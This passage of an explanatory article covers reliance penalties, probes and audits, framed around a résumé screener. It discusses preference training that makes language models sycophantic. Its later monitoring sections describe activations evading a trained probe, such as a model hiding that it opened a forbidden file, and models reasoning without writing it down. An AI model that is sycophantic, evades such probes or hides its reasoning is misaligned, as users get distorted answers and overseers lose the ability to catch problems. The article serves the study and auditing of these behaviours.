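At λ = 1, the weight is −2.5, and women still score five points below men with equal experience. At λ = 9, the weight is −0.5, and the gap is one point, which just meets the limit on the employer's form. No finite λ removes the gap completely. An employer would have to try several values of λ, test each trained model against the form's limits, and check that it still scores experience sensibly.

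The choice of layer determines which part of the model counts as the readout. If the penalty applies at the last layer, almost the whole network precedes it and can adapt by changing what it encodes. In an image experiment, penalties at the last layer gave the best accuracy, but the most accurate ones also made the property hard to detect. Penalties at a middle layer gave somewhat lower accuracy and kept the property easy to detect. For a screener that also writes letters, the middle layer is probably safer.

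The measure matters for the same reason. One that Fel and colleagues use often, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient along v by the activation's own value along v:

ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

Training can bring this to zero in two ways. The readout can stop responding to the direction, which is what the employer wants, or the earlier layers can stop encoding the property, which would make the letters worse. Fel and colleagues found they could prevent the second outcome by blocking the training signal that passes through z·v.

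### Experiments on images

Most experiments with reliance penalties used image models. The landbird and waterbird task had 2,066 training images, all with matching backgrounds. Fel and colleagues again measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing. With a penalty at the last layer of a fully trainable network, accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure, and with a penalty at a middle layer, it was between 85.9% and 93.8%. Heat maps showed that the penalised classifier's attention concentrated on the bird instead of spreading over the background.

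The extra information came from 64 other birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. These 128 images had no labels for the type of bird, so they could not be used as ordinary training examples. They showed only how the activations change with the background. Pairs of résumés under the names Margaret and Martin could serve the same purpose for a screener, without anyone having to decide what score either deserves. Removing the background direction worked about as well as the penalties when the rest of the network stayed fixed, but it also made the background hard to detect.

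The chest X-rays are a more realistic case with less impressive results. Half of the 1,152 training images showed both a collapsed lung and the drain that treats it, and the other half showed neither. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training, and only 56.0% when the same readout was trained on balanced data. Penalties based on a direction from labelled drains closed most of this gap.

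Fel and colleagues then tried to find the shortcut without specifying what to look for. They had already asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which sparse autoencoder features marked tubes. They asked a second version of the agent only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. It selected 38 features, which covered drains but also electrode leads, printed text and image borders. With subspaces built from either agent's features, some penalties did as well as or better than balanced training.

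The process still depended on drain labels. The agents didn't see them, but Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 images from which they built the subspaces, and again to choose the settings. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so classifying one more patient correctly raises a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The experiment is still encouraging for a screener, because an agent might notice a proxy that nobody thought to list.

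The "tongue, else ears" rule for recognising spaniels shows that a penalty can also enforce a conditional constraint. In further tests, Fel and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same pictures of chainsaws, one to rely on the saw and the other on the wood. Covering the saw lowered the first classifier's score by about 63%, and covering the wood lowered the second's by about 75%. Covering the object a classifier was not trained to rely on did little harm to its score.

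The rule for golf balls also worked when a watermark replaced the tee. Covering the watermark lowered the score by about 33%, compared with 6% for covering the ball. An employer might want a similar rule, such as using a work-sample test result if there is one and years of experience otherwise. None of these experiments tested a conditional rule on a language model.

### Experiments on language models

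The language experiments concern sycophancy and start from a puzzle about how a model acquires it. After learning to predict text, the OLMo 3 models go through several more stages of training. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees two replies to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured sycophancy before and after DPO. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly at first, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

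The preference data contained almost nothing that would explain this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. When Fel and colleagues used another language model to look for sycophantic replies, it flagged less than 1% of the data, and more of the rejected replies than of the preferred ones.

Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model writes better replies, but it is 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. In these pairs, better quality therefore always came with a more sycophantic writer, much as sex and experience went together in the screener's training data. Training only on these pairs raised sycophancy to 35%. Swapping the labels so that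 the small model's replies were preferred lowered it to 0.6%.

They then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers. If s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected replies, then

ln(s_C / s_R)

accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. The ratio makes sense here because DPO teaches a model the difference between the two writers. Training on the preferred replies alone, without the rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half of the increase.

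Filtering the data failed because no small group of examples was responsible. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most likely to cause sycophancy, but training on the rest made the model about as sycophantic as training on the full set. A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. They suggest instead drawing the preferred and rejected replies from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by letting a judge choose among replies from many models. Training on such data increased sycophancy much less, and the method requires no access to activations.

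Fel and colleagues kept the original data and added a penalty instead. The readout was the preference margin, or how strongly the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. The penalty discouraged this margin from depending on the direction for giving in to a user. In one run, they found the direction by comparing 2,217 conversations in which the model gave in with 2,489 in which it held firm. They applied gradient × input at layer 17 of 32, with λ = 0.3, and recalculated the direction every ten training steps.

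With a suitable λ, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the average score on six benchmarks was close to that of a model trained with ordinary DPO. The same method worked on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is least precise for the largest model, because ordinary DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic.

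Most of the alternatives did no better than training the model more slowly, which reduces sycophancy but also loses some of the benefits of DPO. The methods that did no better included filtering the data, adjusting the reward for individual replies, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted. Other reliance penalties also failed, including the swap and one that adds random noise along the sycophancy direction. Preventative steering, which adds that direction to the activations during training, worked moderately well.

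Fel and colleagues suspect that the methods that failed need examples in which the behaviour is visible, and this data set has hardly any. They think gradient × input and preventative steering change the direction of the training updates, so the model learns from the same pairs without moving towards sycophancy. They did not test this explanation directly.

The formulas suggest a related reason. With a linear readout, the swap penalty depends on how much replies differ from one another along v, while gradient × input depends on how far they are from zero. If all the replies are about equally sycophantic, the swap penalty is tiny even when the readout would respond to a difference in sycophancy. A larger λ could compensate for the small penalty in a linear model, so this is at most part of the explanation. For the employer, the swap can therefore be a poor penalty for training a screener even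 if it is a good test of a finished one.

The penalty may not have worked by making the readout ignore sycophancy. Fel and colleagues copied five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the model trained with ordinary DPO. When those layers ended at or just after the penalised one, this recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying single layers from after that point recovered none of it. If the later layers had learned to ignore the direction, copying them should have helped. The earlier layers seem instead to have changed what they pass on, although a newly trained probe could still detect sycophancy in their output.

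The sycophancy test also covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A useful assistant should change its answer when the user is right. Anyone who adopts this penalty should also test whether the model accepts valid corrections on questions it first gets wrong.

None of these experiments trained a résumé screener. The sycophancy work was possible because Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate versions of the models. An employer that rents a commercial model can't add a penalty to the model's training, but with an open-weight model it could add one while fine-tuning on its own past scores. Fine-tuning may be a good stage for the penalty, since Goodfire expects most of the early benefit of such methods to come after a model has formed most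 of its representations.

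## Checking that the constraint still holds

A screener can finish training with a penalty of zero and still mark women down. Suppose Screener A, which gives 10 points per year of experience, is trained further on scores from managers who favoured men. A penalty keeps the readout from using the first number in each activation, which represents sex. But the layers before the readout can still learn to subtract half of that number from the second, which represents experience, and in this case they do. Margaret's activation changes from (3, 5) to (3, 3.5), and the activation of a man with the same experience changes from (1, 5) to (1, 4.5). The readout still multiplies the second number by 10, so Margaret gets 35 points and the man gets 45, the same scores Screener B would give them.

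The penalty is zero because it measures only how the score responds to the first number. The employer's swap test would also miss the gap if it used the old direction, because giving Margaret the man's sex number produces (1, 3.5) and leaves her score at 35. The original probe doesn't reveal the gap either, since it still separates women from men by the first number. But if the employer recalculates the difference of means after training, the result is (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Swapping along that direction moves Margaret to (1, 4.5) and raises her score to 45, which reveals the gap.

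A penalty can also be low because it has stopped applying. In one long training run by Fel and colleagues, the activations grew until those of some tokens passed a size limit above which the penalty ignored them.

A probe that fails after training is also weak evidence. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes training a language model against a fixed probe for harmful content. Training moved the activations across the probe's decision boundary, but they still encoded harmfulness linearly and the model's answers remained largely harmful.

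### Where a penalised property can go

Fel and colleagues found that a penalised property can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain there in a form that linear probes can't detect.

The landbird and waterbird classifier became more accurate when it was trained with a penalty fixed to the original background direction, but the direction that represented the background drifted away from the penalised one.

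A small linear model helps explain this. Fel and colleagues deleted the direction that represented an unwanted feature, then continued training. As long as the feature would reduce the remaining errors, training pushes the earlier layers to represent it again. The new copy grows along the direction the readout already uses, because only changes along that direction affect the output. In their simulation, the correlation between the feature and a number the readout used rose from 0.02 to 0.61. This is also why sex ended up in the experience number in the example above.

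When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction up to date, the gradient × input penalty removed information about the background. For each type of bird, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged. Under the plain gradient penalty, those averages moved but stayed apart. When the background information seemed to disappear from the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe couldn't find it. This is fairly good evidence that it was gone, because the probe was more powerful than the readout.

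### How an image model recovered an erased background

Fel and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about the background from a middle layer of their image model, but linear probes could detect it again within two layers. This is the clearest case of a property surviving in nonlinear form. They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random image with the property than to a random image without it. Suppose a probe for water gives two water images 0.9 and 0.4, and two land images 0.6 and 0.2. The water image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

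At the edited layer, the original linear probe scored 0.44, even lower than the new linear probe's 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98.

The average activations for land and water now matched, but the activations still varied in different directions for the two backgrounds. The earlier example with two numbers, each 1 or −1, which are equal in group A and opposite in group B, shows how later layers can exploit this. Many networks contain a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer can use it to compute

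ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = |z₁ + z₂|

The result is 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so any linear probe or readout after that layer can identify the group.

### Re-estimating the direction during training

If a property's direction changes during training, an obvious remedy is to recalculate it at intervals and penalise the new direction. Fel and colleagues tested several intervals on the bird classifier. When they updated the direction every 50 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background kept falling. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated it every 5,000 steps, reliance increased again between updates, and accuracy fell temporarily after each one.

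How often to check depends on how fast the model's representation of the property changes. It changes faster when the learning rate is high and when using the property would still remove many errors. Each update to the constraint also blocks the model's current way of using the property, which raises the training error, so training again favors rebuilding it.

Updating very often can create a different problem. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased an unwanted feature along its latest direction. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

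| Steps between erasures | Variation in the feature that a linear probe explained | Accuracy just after a new erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 or more | 90–93% | About 50% |
| 10 or fewer | At most 1.4% | 80% |

With frequent erasures, the linear probe found almost nothing, but an accuracy of 80% is impossible without the feature. The network had moved the feature into a nonlinear form, and a nonlinear probe could explain 99% of its variation. With less frequent erasures, the feature stayed easy to detect, but accuracy fell below 65.2% after each new erasure because the rebuilt feature shared a direction with information that the network was allowed to use. Similarly, erasing (2, −1) from the retrained screener would remove some of the information about experience.

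This was a single run of a tiny network, and it used erasure instead of a penalty, so it doesn't show that frequent updates would spoil a reliance penalty. The result also depended on a nonlinear layer after the edit. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, the hidden feature was still there but the network couldn't use it, and accuracy fell to 50%. A language model has many nonlinear layers after a middle layer, so an employer that updates its penalty often should also check with nonlinear probes.

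### Five levels of monitoring

"Sex is still detectable" can mean that the original probe still works or that a new probe does. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | What the auditor does | What failure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reuses the original probe | The property may have moved, changed form or disappeared. |
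| 2 | Trains a new linear probe at the same layer | The layer probably doesn't encode the property linearly. A nonlinear form may remain. |
| 3 | Trains a new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer has probably lost the property, unless the probe was too weak or had too few examples. |
| 4 | Trains probes at other layers | Those layers probably don't encode it in a form that these probes can read. |
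| 5 | Has a separate model read the input or output | That model can't infer the property from the text. This is not evidence about the activations. |

Probes will normally still detect the property in layers before the edit, which is no reason for concern. If they detect it in a later layer after it seemed absent at the edited one, either the probes at the edited layer missed it or it came from another token.

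In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments on language models, a new linear probe was enough to detect the constrained concept. After they trained a model with the sycophancy penalty, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe scored 1.

The old probe lost more accuracy when training could adjust the activations directly to lower its score. In one experiment, a model solved number puzzles and lost reward when a probe detected that it was opening a file it had been told not to read. If the probe's score only changed the reward, the probe's accuracy after training was 87–90%. If training could also lower the score by changing the activations, accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. A new linear probe reached 97–98% in every case. Developers who want to keep a probe for monitoring should therefore avoid training that can adjust the activations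 directly to lower its score.

A probe can keep working after the property's direction has moved. When Fel and colleagues trained a model to give fewer harmful answers, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees in one run. The original probe still scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 without the training penalty. In a longer run that trained through the probe, the original probe scored 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes scored 0.83–0.87 in the same run.

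Using an old probe from a different layer doesn't solve the problem. In these runs, the penalty applied at layer 19, but the old probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards because the training signal also changed earlier layers. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* supports fitting new probes, because even when the researchers retrained their probe throughout training, a newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

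Fel and colleagues don't claim these levels would catch everything. A model could spread a property over several layers or tokens, or encode it in a combination of many features that a typical nonlinear probe would struggle to learn. They also say it's still an open question whether their mostly favourable results hold for the largest models and training runs.

All five levels test only whether someone can detect a property, so the employer still has to test the score itself.

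### An acceptance procedure

Before using the screener, the employer could go through these steps:

1. Fix the version of the model, the prompt and any edits, and write down the limits before seeing any results.
2. Score pairs of résumés that differ only in cues to sex, and compare both the scores and the invitations.
3. Recalculate the sex direction on the finished model and repeat the swap test at every token of the résumé.
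4. Check that the permitted inferences still work.
5. Repeat the tests with cues and formats that played no part in training.
6. Train new linear and nonlinear probes for sex at the chosen layer and at later ones.
7. Repeat everything after any further training, and after any change to the prompt.

Suppose the employer tests 2,000 pairs. In 60 pairs only the man's version gets an invitation, in 40 only the woman's does, and in the other 1,900 the decisions match. The gap is

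(60 − 40) / 2,000 = 1 percentage point

Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between samples of this size, is

√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.02 to 1.98 points, so the true gap could be almost nothing or almost two points. Whether the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level depends on which standard test is used. McNemar's test, which uses an approximation, gives a p-value of 0.046, while an exact calculation gives 0.057.

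Whether the screener passes depends on the gap the employer allows. If the limit is 2 points, the whole interval is just inside it. If the limit is 1 point, the result is inconclusive and shouldn't be called a pass, even though the measured gap of 1 point doesn't exceed the limit. Testing 8,000 pairs would halve the width of the interval, so the same measured gap would have a range of about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

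Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the screener invites about 30% of applicants, comparing 2,000 men with 2,000 unrelated women would give a margin of error of about ±2.8 points instead of ±1. In the mortgage study, 12 of the 1,500 pairs differed in one direction and 10 in the other, so the same paired calculation gives a gap of 0.13 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.7.

The gap also doesn't show how many people the names affected. The decision changed in 100 of the 2,000 pairs, or 5%, which matters to those applicants even though most of the changes cancel out. Some of these changes may be noise, and the employer can estimate how many by scoring 2,000 unchanged résumés twice. If 90 decisions change between runs, the names probably explain few of the 100. If only 5 change, the names are affecting decisions in both directions.

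For the permitted inferences, the form requires the right title in at least 99% of letters to applicants who state one. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the probability of seeing no mistakes in 299 letters would be just under 5%. The employer therefore needs at least 299 letters without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the requirement is met, and more letters if it finds any mistakes. It should also confirm that the score still responds to experience and work samples, because a screener that gives everyone 50 points would pass every test of whether sex affects the score.

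Testing many unseen cues and formats makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the employer tests 20 combinations, such as women's colleges in a bulleted list, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a fair screener has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A sensible rule is to repeat any failed test on new pairs and reject the screener if it fails again. The employer should not retrain the screener on the failed pairs and then test it on the same pairs, since it could learn those examples without changing how it treats other pairs.

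The probe results determine whether the swap test was informative. If only a new linear probe can detect the applicant's sex, the employer has to base the swap on a newly estimated direction. If only a nonlinear probe can detect it, swapping along a single direction won't properly test reliance, and the paired résumés become the main evidence. If no probe can detect it, the letters are likely to fail their test.

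### What outsiders need

An outsider who can only submit résumés and read the scores can run the paired tests and try new cues and formats. These checks are a large part of the procedure, and they would have exposed the retrained screener at the start of this section. The outsider can't run the swap test or train new probes, because both require access to the activations.

For a full check, an outsider needs the specification with its lists of proxies and limits, the exact model version and prompt that recruiters use, permission to read and edit activations at the chosen layer, and labelled résumés that the developer has never used. The outsider also needs to know which probes, pairs and directions the developer trained on, since those are the most likely to give a reassuring result. The developer has to report any later training, because a certificate issued before that training is little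 evidence that the constraint still holds.

Developers may refuse to hand over a model's weights, and employers may be unable to share applicants' data. One solution is for independent evaluators to work inside the company, on its own systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes this for the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. The evaluators would test specific safety claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way. An employer could similarly claim that its constraint covers every prompt and model version used to score applicants, list them, and let evaluators look for exceptions.

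### Monitors that read activations

Between full checks, a company could monitor activations while the model is in use. Probes do this for properties chosen beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require choosing properties in advance. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions can include facts about a user that the monitored model could infer from context, such as gender and occupation.

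Such a tool might reveal that a screener represents a property nobody thought to protect. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and even an accurate description wouldn't show that the score relies on the property.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explains that people may catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The interpretability team therefore considers it urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, an employer should likewise use a monitor only to supplement the paired tests, and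 repeat those tests on schedule even if the monitor has reported nothing.
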